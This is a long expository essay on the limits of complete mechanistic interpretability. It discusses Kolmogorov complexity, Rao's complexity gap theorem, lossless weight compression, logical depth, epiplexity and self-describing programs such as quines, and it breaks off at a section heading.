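# Can a neural network be fully explained by a smaller analysis? The limits of complete mechanistic interpretability

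## What would count as a complete explanation of a neural network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by working out the algorithm that its weights carry out. Developers design the training procedure but not the method the trained network uses to solve its task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that they almost never understand that method. The field's most ambitious aim is a complete explanation, one that accounts for everything the network does. Whether a large network can have such an explanation, and whether the explanation could be smaller than the network, depends on what "complete" and "smaller" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

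### Weights and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The neurons' outputs, called activations, vary with the input. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

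A network with four weights can show the difference between listing a network's weights and explaining what it computes. The network takes a single number x. One neuron multiplies x by 1 and applies ReLU, another multiplies x by −1 and applies ReLU, and the output is the sum of the two results, each with a weight of 1. For the input 3, the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For the input −3, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. The network computes the absolute value of x. The list of weights (1, −1, 1, 1) does not include this fact, though a reader can quickly work it out from them.

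The problem changes with the size of the network. A network with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 2 terabytes, and someone reading one weight per second without a break would need about 31,700 years to read them all. A small research network with 300 weights takes up 600 bytes at the same precision and could be read at the same rate in five minutes.

Researchers can observe every weight and activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point in the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to that of a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will. The difficulty is working out what the numbers mean. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, liken the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled computer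 program. The instructions determine everything the program does, but to understand it, someone must first work out what each stored value stands for and name it. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, calls this "quite a deep analogy", in which the parameters are the program and the network's architecture is the machine that runs it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the algorithm's physical or numerical implementation. The four-weight network's goal is to compute the absolute value of its input. Its algorithm is to let positive numbers through, flip the sign of negative ones, and add the results. Its implementation is the four weights. Someone who has a large network's weights knows its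 implementation completely but, from the weights alone, knows very little about its goal or algorithm.

### Features and circuits

To describe the algorithm, researchers need units larger than a single weight. The usual units are features and circuits, as defined in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations. Some neurons in InceptionV1, for example, respond to curves at a particular angle, and others respond to dog heads. A circuit is a group of features, and the weights that connect them, that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. In one circuit, a neuron that responds to cars has incoming weights that let window features excite it in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features excite it in the lower part.

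Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that the curve neurons detect curves. For example, they synthesised images that excite the neurons most, and rotated photographs to see whether one neuron stopped responding as its neighbour became active. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the circuit. *Visualizing Weights* also discusses these small weights, which analysts usually ignore because there are too many to inspect, and says it is not known how much of the explanation lies in them.

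Features do not always correspond one-to-one with neurons. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another neuron with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations between meanings. Olah and colleagues attributed part of the problem to what they called superposition. In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mostly to dogs. This saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

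For this reason, most researchers now look for features among directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis with known exceptions. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can express.

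A correlation between activations and a property is not enough to establish a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, require that the activations carry information about the property and that the network use this information in its task. They also require that an intervention on the activations can make the network treat an input that lacks the property as having it.

### The aim of full reverse engineering

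*Zoom In* also set the field's most ambitious aim. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked what people would find if they were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. The series of articles that followed in the online journal Distill proposed to do this for InceptionV1, whose roughly 10,000 neurons seemed few enough for a group to study. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits Olah as one of the first to try to understand all the pieces of a network systematically.

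Later statements of the aim differ in strength. Bereska and Gavves write that the field aims to "completely specify" a network's computation, potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. They distinguish this comprehensive interpretability from partial interpretability, which covers selected behaviours and which researchers often apply to larger models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe the more modest aim of breaking networks into components that are easier to understand than the whole. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Prediction on arbitrary inputs is close to completeness, but a practical goal might require understanding only a small part of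 the mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a definition of the field itself. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it has four properties:

- It is model-level: it concerns the network alone, and not the surrounding software that prompts the network or picks words from its output.
- It is ontic: it refers to things that really exist inside the network, and not to convenient fictions.
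- It is causal-mechanistic: it follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable: it yields predictions that a test could refute.

These four properties describe the kind of explanation researchers want, but they do not specify how much of the network it must cover or how closely it must match the network. For example, a correct account of one curve detector has all four properties but covers only a small part of the network.

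### Four standards of completeness

Suppose that an explanation is detailed enough to run, in the way that one runs a program, so that its results can stand beside those of the network. Such an explanation could be complete in four senses, each more demanding than the one before:

1. It gives the same outputs as the network on a stated input distribution.
2. It gives the same outputs as the network on every possible input.
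3. It gives the same outputs on every input, and it reaches them through the same internal causal steps.
4. It does all of this in a form that a person can follow.

An input distribution is a range of inputs, with their probabilities, over which someone makes a claim about a network. For the four-weight network, the explanation "the output equals the input" is correct for every positive number but wrong for every negative one, so testing it only on positive numbers would never reveal the error. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suspects that this problem gets worse as language models improve. If someone destroyed 95% of the circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, its outputs might look quite different. In the far larger GPT-4, he conjectures, the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. If so, an explanation that omitted most of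 GPT-4's circuits could score well on ordinary text, because the omission would matter on unusual inputs, which barely affect an average score.

Requiring the explanation to agree with the network on every input closes this gap, but nobody can confirm that agreement by testing them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different texts of just ten tokens. Researchers would have to show the agreement by reasoning about the network's weights.

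An explanation can match a network's outputs perfectly and still get the mechanism wrong. The procedure "square the input, then take the positive square root" gives the right answer for the four-weight network on every number, but the network never squares anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what a network really computes. Behavioural faithfulness is agreement in outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that, at each layer, the intermediate values implied by the explanation closely match the network's activations for inputs from a given distribution. The strict standard in the list above requires this match on every input.

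The difference matters when someone edits the network. Changing the weight −1 to −2 makes the output for −3 become 6. Anyone who knows that one neuron handles the negative numbers can predict this, but the square-root account doesn't help. Olah and colleagues proposed as a general test that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Researchers run similar tests on activations. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, a language model processes a phrase about the Colosseum, and the experimenter stores its activations. The experimenter then swaps one of them in while the model processes a phrase about the Eiffel Tower. If the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation plays a causal role in recalling the location.

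Bereska and Gavves rank three tests of whole explanations by strictness. The strictest, causal abstraction, treats both the network and the explanation as causal models and swaps activations to check that the two correspond. A more permissive test checks this consistency only one step away from each intervention. Causal scrubbing, the most permissive, replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and measures how well the network still performs. The same explanation can therefore count as faithful under one test but not another.

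A copy of the weights, together with instructions for running them, gives the same outputs as the network on every input, through the same internal steps. It is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Only the requirement that a person can follow the explanation rules it out, and this requirement is the hardest to make exact because it depends on the person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation varies with the concepts its reader already has and with what the reader wants to do. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A rough explanation may be enough for a crude intervention, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a precise one, and at maximal precision an explanation includes a lot of noise along with the structure.

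A network might also rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which no human could grasp even with help. Their Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important about a network, and a weaker version covers only most of the important behaviour. They argue that the field needs at least the weaker version to be true, but they offer no argument that either version is true.

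### Four costs of an explanation

A copy of the weights is already faithful, so the interesting question is whether something smaller or easier could replace it. "Smaller" can refer to four quantities, and reducing one may not reduce the others. Each open question about complete explanation concerns one or two of these quantities. These questions also involve both the subject network, which is the network being explained, and the interpreter, which is the person or program that holds and uses the explanation.

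One resource an explanation requires is storage, the number of bits needed to write it down. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates three measures of simplicity that people often confuse: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The background theory matters because the words "Fourier transform" are enough for a mathematician but would take a chapter to explain to a newcomer. Two questions about storage are whether a shorter description can reproduce a network exactly and whether a system has room for a full description of itself.

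A short and faithful explanation of a network could exist but be impractical to find. Similarly, two 300-digit prime numbers fit on one page, and a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody has a practical method for recovering them from their product on an ordinary computer.

Explanations also differ in how much work they take to use. A table of a language model's answers to all 10^47 ten-token texts would need only one look-up per question, but it would be too large to store. The weights take up far less room, though a network that uses all of them needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. Whether an analysis can predict a network's behaviour with less work than running it is therefore a separate question from how long the analysis is.

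Finally, an explanation may be too long or too complicated for one person to understand. An explanation a thousand times smaller than the trillion-weight network would still fill 2 gigabytes, or about 4,000 plain-text books of half a million characters each. A shorter explanation isn't necessarily easier to follow, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. This limit applies only when the interpreter is a person. A program that used an explanation to monitor another network would still need storage and computation, but it could use an explanation that no human had ever read in full.

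## Can a shorter description reproduce a network exactly?

Engineers can store a large language model in about 30% less space than its usual weight file, without changing any of its outputs. Yet a theorem from 2025 seems to rule out any perfect explanation simpler than the network itself. Both results hold because a network's weight file can be far longer than its shortest possible description.

### The shortest possible program

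The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. The program doesn't have to compute those outputs the way the network does. For the four-weight network in the previous section, any program that returns the absolute value of x qualifies, with or without two neurons.

K(f) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so the values of K(f) in two languages never differ by more than the length of an interpreter, whatever f is. The choice of language is therefore unimportant for large functions, as long as it is made beforehand. Otherwise, someone could invent a language that includes a whole trillion-weight network as a single command, and the constant would be as large as the network.

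A counting argument proves that most functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their outputs. A function that turns ten bits into one bit has a table of 1,024 one-bit entries, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Each program is a string of bits and computes at most one function. Only 2^1014 − 1 strings have 1,013 bits or fewer, so fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a program at least 11 bits shorter than its table.

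However, trained networks are not typical functions. A language model's weights already describe its answers in far less space than a table of them would, and the counting argument does not show whether an even shorter description exists.

Producing a shorter program that reproduces a network proves that the network is compressible, but nobody can prove that a large network is close to its shortest form. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which says that for any fixed system of axioms there is a number L such that nobody can prove that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than L. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes.

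### Rao's complexity gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to study the trade-off between an explanation's length and its accuracy. An explanation here is any function g that takes the same inputs as the network f and approximates its outputs. It need not describe the network's internal steps. The explanation error function, ε_f(k), is the smallest error that any g with Kolmogorov complexity K(g) ≤ k can reach. The explanation complexity function, κ_f(δ), is the smallest number of bits that brings the error down to δ. The two functions are dual, meaning that ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ), so they describe the same curve. The error never rises as k increases, because a higher limit still allows every shorter explanation.

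The central result is the complexity gap theorem. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

This is correct, but it nearly restates the definition, because no program is shorter than the shortest program. Rao concludes that nobody can explain a model perfectly with a representation simpler than the model itself. That is true if "the model itself" means its shortest program, but it does not follow for the weight file, which does not appear in the theorem.

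The theorem also leaves open how large the error has to be. Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input, is the smallest distance between a correct output and any other possible output. That distance is the largest possible error for a network that answers only yes or no, but it is close to zero for one that outputs real numbers. For example, if a network follows a simple rule but adds a patternless disturbance in the ninth decimal place, its Kolmogorov complexity could be enormous, yet a one-line explanation would still be accurate to eight decimals. Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error. The gap theorem alone is not enough to establish that conclusion, because it allows short explanations whose errors are too small to matter.

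### An exception on an input that never occurs

People who test explanations usually measure the average error over an input distribution. Rao claims that this error, too, stays above zero for every explanation shorter than K(f). The claim fails when some inputs have probability zero, as a network with one neuron shows.

A network with one neuron can output 1 for a password s of 1,000 random bits and 0 for every other 1,000-bit input. The neuron has a weight of 1 wherever s has a 1, and a weight of −1 wherever s has a 0. It subtracts a constant, one less than the number of 1s in s, from the weighted sum of the input bits and then applies ReLU. For the short password 101, the weights are 1, −1 and 1, and the constant is 1. The input 101 gives 2 − 1 = 1, while every other input gives zero or a negative number, which ReLU turns into 0.

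Anyone with a program for this network could recover the password by trying every input until the output was 1. K(f) is therefore about as large as the complexity of the password, which is close to 1,000 bits for nearly every choice of s. The explanation "the output is always 0" takes a few dozen bits. If the password never occurs in the input distribution, this explanation has an average error of zero, although it is far shorter than K(f).

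The proof has an error in its second case, which covers distributions that leave some inputs out. It replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with f on all the inputs that can occur. The error is to conclude that this function and a list of corrections for the remaining inputs would together be a shorter description of f than K(f), which is impossible, without accounting for the length of the corrections. In the example, the correction is the password itself, so the total is no shorter than K(f) and there is no contradiction.

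A weaker statement is true. The shortest explanation with zero average error is as long as the simplest function that agrees with f on every input with nonzero probability, and this function can be much simpler than f. Even when every input is possible, an explanation can leave out part of f and have almost no average error. If all 1,000-bit inputs are equally likely and f outputs 1 only for a planted password, the explanation "always 0" has an average error of 2^−1000. This is greater than zero, as the theorem requires, but too small to detect by testing random inputs. The omission doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict ordinary outputs, but it does to someone looking for the password.

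Rao also overstates how inaccurate shorter explanations of random functions must be. Rao claims that, for nearly every function from n bits to one bit, any explanation shorter than the full table by at least a little more than n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But a program that stores three quarters of the table and answers 0 for the rest is a quarter shorter than the table and wrong on only about one eighth of the inputs, since about half of its guesses are right. The published proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. Explanations of even a patternless function can therefore be shortened gradually, with a few more errors for each saving in length.

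### Explaining only a region

An explanation can also be shorter if it covers only inputs near a particular point. Rao analyses this for functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. One way to approximate such a function is to divide the input space into small cubes and store one output value for each. With ten input variables between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the range of each variable must be divided into 16 parts, which gives 16^10, or about a trillion, values to store. A single value is enough for inputs within 0.1 of a chosen point.

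Rao claims that for larger regions the length still grows only with the logarithm of the region's radius, but the proof does not count all the bits the program needs. The program can work out which small cell an input falls into, but it must also return the right value for that cell, and the proof omits the bits that store those values. If the radius doubles to 0.2, the number of cells is on the order of 2^10, or about a thousand. Restricting an explanation to a region shortens it, but the reduction shrinks quickly as the region grows.

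The trillion values are also a worst case, because these bounds don't account for any structure a function has beyond its smoothness. For example, the average of ten numbers changes just as gently with its inputs, but a single line of code describes the average of any number of inputs.

### Redundancy in the weight file

None of this establishes how far a real network's K(f) lies below the size of its weight file. Engineers have found some redundancy in how the weights are stored. Language models commonly store each weight in BFloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's scale) and seven for the remaining digits. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found that trained models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and some far more often than others, so an exponent carries about 2.6 bits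 of information on average. By giving frequent exponents shorter codes, they reduced the 405-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 from 812 to 551 gigabytes, with outputs identical to the last bit.

*ZipServ* (2026) reports the same pattern in three other language models, with between 2.57 and 2.74 bits per exponent, so this method cannot compress their weights below about 10.6 bits each. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) describes a similar lossless method for weights stored in 8 bits and tests it on models with up to 671 billion weights.

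The signs and the remaining digits may still be compressible, even though they look like noise because all their values occur about equally often. Before training starts, a program usually sets a network's weights with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A short program and a seed can therefore reproduce an entire untrained network with a trillion weights, even though it would look like noise under the same frequency analysis.

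Lossless compression of this kind also preserves every weight, which is more than an exact copy of the function requires. Swapping the two neurons of the four-weight network, together with their connections, changes the file but not the function. A layer of n hidden neurons has n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) possible orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them. A file that records one order therefore uses log2(n!) bits on an arbitrary choice. That is one bit for two neurons and about 43,250 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes, for a layer of 4,096. If each neuron in the larger layer has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, the layer takes up 67 megabytes, so the order accounts for less than 0.01% of it.

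Scale is also arbitrary, since doubling the weight into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. For example, (2, −1, 0.5, 1) describes the same function as (1, −1, 1, 1). Symmetries like these mean that K(f) is not the size of the weight file, but using them shortens the description very little. Much larger reductions, where they exist, come from how the weights were produced.

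### The training recipe as an exact description

If all the random choices in training come from a recorded seed, and the machines carry out every operation in the same order with the same rounding, a second run produces exactly the same weights. The training code, data and seed together then describe the network exactly, so K(f) cannot be much greater than their combined length.

For some networks this description is very short. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the trained network holds megabytes of weights. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most slightly more than the length of the rules and the algorithm.

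A language model's recipe includes its training text, which may be larger than the model. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would occupy 200 gigabytes. Even if an excellent compressor reduced the training text to 3 bits per token, it would take up 3.75 terabytes, almost 19 times as much. K(f) is at most the smaller of the two sizes, plus a constant, so here the weight file gives the better bound.

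Most of the text's length comes from details that the network never learns. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid paying for these details by changing how the network learns. They train a "student" network on text that it generates itself, while a "teacher" network, trained on real data, chooses among the samples:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from a known seed.
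2. The teacher accepts one of them, by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's own probabilities.
3. The encoder writes down the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on it.

Anyone who has the list of numbers can replay the student's training without the teacher. Each number takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far their predictions differ. When their predictions agree, the number takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is. For language models whose size and amount of training data are well balanced for the computing budget, the whole code takes about 1 bit per weight. At that rate, a billion-weight student needs about 125 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes.

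The code reproduces the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher. The method therefore produces a compressible network that performs almost as well as the teacher, and does not compress a network already trained in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the code lengths without writing out the codes, because finding the accepted samples can be too slow to be practical. Still, among models with the same prediction error, the larger ones had much shorter codes, which is strong evidence against using the number of weights to measure complexity.

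### Why a short recipe explains little

AlphaZero's training recipe meets the strictest demands for accuracy, because it reproduces the network's outputs on every input by the same internal steps. It is also short enough for a person to read. But someone who has read it still does not know why the network ranks one move above another. To find out, they would have to run the training, which would leave them with the same unexplained weights.

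Charles Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, describes logical depth, which measures what the recipe lacks. An object's logical depth is the computing time needed to produce it from a description of nearly minimal length. A random string is shallow because its shortest description is a copy of the string, which a computer prints at once. A string of zeros is shallow too. An object is deep if it has a short description but every such description takes a long time to run.

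According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Bennett first considered the running time of the single shortest program. But two programs of almost equal length can have very different running times, and a tiny change can decide which is the shortest. The later definition therefore also allows programs that are nearly the shortest, and it has two parameters. An object has depth d at a significance of s bits if every program that produces it in less than time d could be compressed by at least s bits. Suppose a self-play recipe takes up 100 kilobytes and the finished weights 50 megabytes. The weight file is then a fast program with 49.9 megabytes of redundancy, which nobody can remove without accepting the recipe's long running time.

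*On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that some sequences of strings have shortest programs whose running times grow faster than any computable function. The shortest exact description of an object can therefore take too long to run to be useful.

Nobody has proved that trained networks are deep, meaning that no description of them can be both short and fast. A proof would have to show that every fast program that reproduces the network is long, and the weight file is only one fast program. A mechanistic explanation might be longer than the recipe but shorter than the weights, and still quick to use. Researchers use compact proofs to study the separate question of whether an argument about a network can be short when the network's description is long.

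Finzi and colleagues build a limit on computing time into their measure of information. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data and run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The remaining bits measure what looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity because no observer with realistic computing power can find any pattern in it, even though a short program produces it.

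Their experiments with cellular automata show why a useful description can be longer than the shortest one. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates step by step. Each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule completely. Under rule 54, small patterns form, travel along the row and collide. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the row after many steps. With little computing power, the best models predicted the final row directly, and their epiplexity grew as they learned more. Above a certain amount of computing power, models that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that the models predicting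 the final row directly had learned about the patterns and their collisions, while the others had found the simple rule and applied it repeatedly.

The eight-bit rule is exact and shorter than a catalogue of patterns, which is only approximate. But the catalogue is more useful to someone who cannot apply the rule thousands of times. The same may be true of a network and its training recipe. Epiplexity does not measure whether a person could understand the result, though, because the best program within the time limit may be an opaque neural network.

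The measure also helps explain why the recipe for a language model is so long. Finzi and colleagues estimated the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small images by training models with up to 160 million weights. Text contained the most structure, but structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information in all three, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. The list of training data in a recipe therefore consists mostly of information that a model of this size cannot turn into anything general.

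### Do rules miss the valuable part?

The descriptions so far had to be exact, but not readable. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, considers descriptions that people can read, and argues that no set of readable rules could capture what makes language models useful. Cheng assumes, for contradiction, that a language model can be fully explained, meaning that a set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on all inputs. Such rules are equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. But forty years of experience have shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, so the rules cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that the explainable part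 of a model is what expert systems could already do, and that the valuable part is everything else.

The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step it means any set of readable rules, however long, and in the fourth it means the systems people actually built. The rules that engineers collected from specialists were too weak, but that does not show that every possible set of rules is too weak.

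A complete set of rules for a language model exists. A computer runs the model by following exact instructions to multiply, add and compare numbers of finite precision, and anyone could write these instructions as if-then statements. Cheng comes close to conceding this in a passage about a master butcher from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese text, which says that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, although nobody could write it in practice. The obstacle is then the length of the manual and the capacity of its reader, rather than rules being the wrong kind of thing. The history of expert systems does not establish how long the shortest usable manual would be.

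Cheng also argues that rules should fail because language and logic are discrete, while a network is a continuous system in which everything influences everything else. Any verbal account would therefore lose something, as a mosaic copy of an oil painting does. But a network on a digital computer is also discrete, since each BFloat16 weight has one of 65,536 possible values. Words may still be a clumsy way to describe billions of such values, but in principle they need not lose anything.

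Even if every set of readable rules left something out, the omitted part might not be the valuable part. The password network's 1,000 random bits are hard to compress, but they contribute nothing in ordinary use. Readable rules can also capture something valuable. Vision was one of the abilities that hand-written rules handled badly, yet the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues built by hand behaved much like the trained ones.

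That example also shows a limit of the historical evidence. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", and the engineers who built expert systems in the 1980s depended on what specialists could tell them. No one can report how their brain detects a curve. Researchers can read a network's weights and intervene in its computation, which gives them a source of rules that those engineers lacked. So far, though, the example covers only a small part of one image classifier, and the failure of expert systems is still a fair warning that a readable account of a whole language model might have to be very long.

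## Can a system store and run a full description of itself, or of something larger?

A very long account of a network could still be useful if a program held it instead of a person. That program could be the network itself, or a system built around it, but there is a strong intuition that no system can hold a complete description of itself. A perfect map of England, spread out on a field in England, would have to show the map, which would have to show a smaller map, and so on without end. Similarly, a network that fully described itself would seem to need extra parts to hold the description, beyond those that do its ordinary work. The extra parts would need describing too, so every network would need a larger one to explain it.

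The intuition is right about some kinds of description and wrong about others. A system might describe its program, its state at one moment, or all its future behaviour. For a language model, the program is the weights and the short code that runs them. The state is everything in memory, including the activations. The behaviour is the model's output for every possible input.

### A program that contains its own text

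The regress of maps within maps does not arise for programs. An instruction in English shows why:

Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down all of it, including the quotation. The quotation contains only the words before it. It doesn't need to contain a copy of itself because the instruction uses it twice, once as plain text to produce the first half and once in quotation marks to produce the second.

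Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. This is one in the language Python:

    s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)

The quoted text is a template, and %r marks a slot in it. The final command puts the template, with its quotation marks, into its own slot and prints the result. (The doubled percent sign prints as a single one.)

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that could build a copy of itself from loose parts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes its components. A constructor builds whatever a blueprint specifies, a copier duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller operates both. The blueprint covers these three components but not itself. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint, has the constructor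 build a new machine from one, and attaches the other to the new machine.

A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 covers every case of this kind. As *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out, Kleene's proof in effect constructs a self-reproducing program, although nobody had yet built a computer. Let P be any computation that takes a program's text and an input x. Kleene's recursion theorem says that there is a program e that, given x, does what P does when given e's own text and x. The construction has three steps:

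1. Write a program D that takes a text t and an input x. D first forms the text "t with t built in", which means the program t with a copy of t fixed as its first input. D then applies P to this new text and x.
2. Let d be the text of D.
3. Let e be "d with d built in".

Running e on x means running D on d and x. D then forms the text "d with d built in", which is e, and applies P to it. For example, e outputs its own length if P counts characters, and runs itself if P runs the program it receives.

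Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent form of the theorem. If a computer can always finish calculating a function f that turns program texts into program texts, then some program e behaves exactly like f(e). They apply it to a program that simulates its own first T steps, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called introspection. The limit T is necessary because an unlimited simulation might never finish.

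Such a program can never simulate the end of its current run. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the program has always taken more steps than it has simulated. But it can simulate a shorter run from start to finish. Likewise, a system built around a language model can start a second copy of the model on a different prompt and record everything the copy does.

The theorem guarantees that some program with the desired behaviour can use its own text, but it does not guarantee this for every program. Training a network does not give it a list of its own weights, but an engineer can provide one by combining the weight file with a short program that can both run the file and read it as data. The program reproduces its own text, as a quine does, and gets the weights from the file.

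According to Zhang and colleagues, a self-describing system has to carry each of its functions twice, once as a working part and once as a description. This is true of von Neumann's machine, whose blueprint does nothing by itself, but a computer can run the same file that it copies. A trillion 16-bit weights therefore need one 2-terabyte file rather than two, and only the short copying program has to appear in both forms. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a network could describe its weights only approximately, because weights are numerical and not symbolic, but a program can copy 16-bit numbers exactly.

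### A memory cannot hold every possible state of itself

A quine reproduces its own text but not the contents of the computer's memory while it runs. For the contents of memory, the intuition about the box is largely correct, as a counting argument shows. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states. Suppose M of the bits hold a description of the whole memory and the rest do something else. The description can take only 2^M values, and each value describes one state, so at most 2^M of the 2^N states can contain a correct description of themselves. If a 1,000-bit memory uses 990 bits for the description, at most one state in 1,024 describes itself correctly, and each further bit used for something else halves that maximum.

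A memory can hold a full description of some of its own states. If it is otherwise blank, for example, a short note can record that the rest is blank. Compression lets a memory describe many other orderly states, but no compression method works for every state.

A second memory can hold a complete snapshot of the first. The snapshot describes the first memory but not the pair, and it goes out of date as soon as the first memory changes. A snapshot is often good enough. For example, a researcher who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer can save the activations from that run and study them later.

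Thomas Breuer proved a more general version for physical systems in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995). He showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. The central step, as *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) presents it, is that an observer cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if both leave the observer in the same state. In a finite system such pairs must exist, because the observer has fewer possible states than the whole. The argument covers only present states, so it does not rule out an observer learning a past state or knowing the rules by which the system works.

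Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves a result that appears to contradict Breuer's. The paper uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that entire universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can reproduce everything that happens in the universe, and that the universe can contain any Turing machine. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

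The two results are compatible because Wolpert's computer can add any finite amount of memory as it runs, so there is no fixed number of bits to which the counting argument could apply. Simulating a period of the universe's history also takes the computer longer than the period itself, so by the time it has worked out a state, that state is in the past.

### Predictions that a system can read

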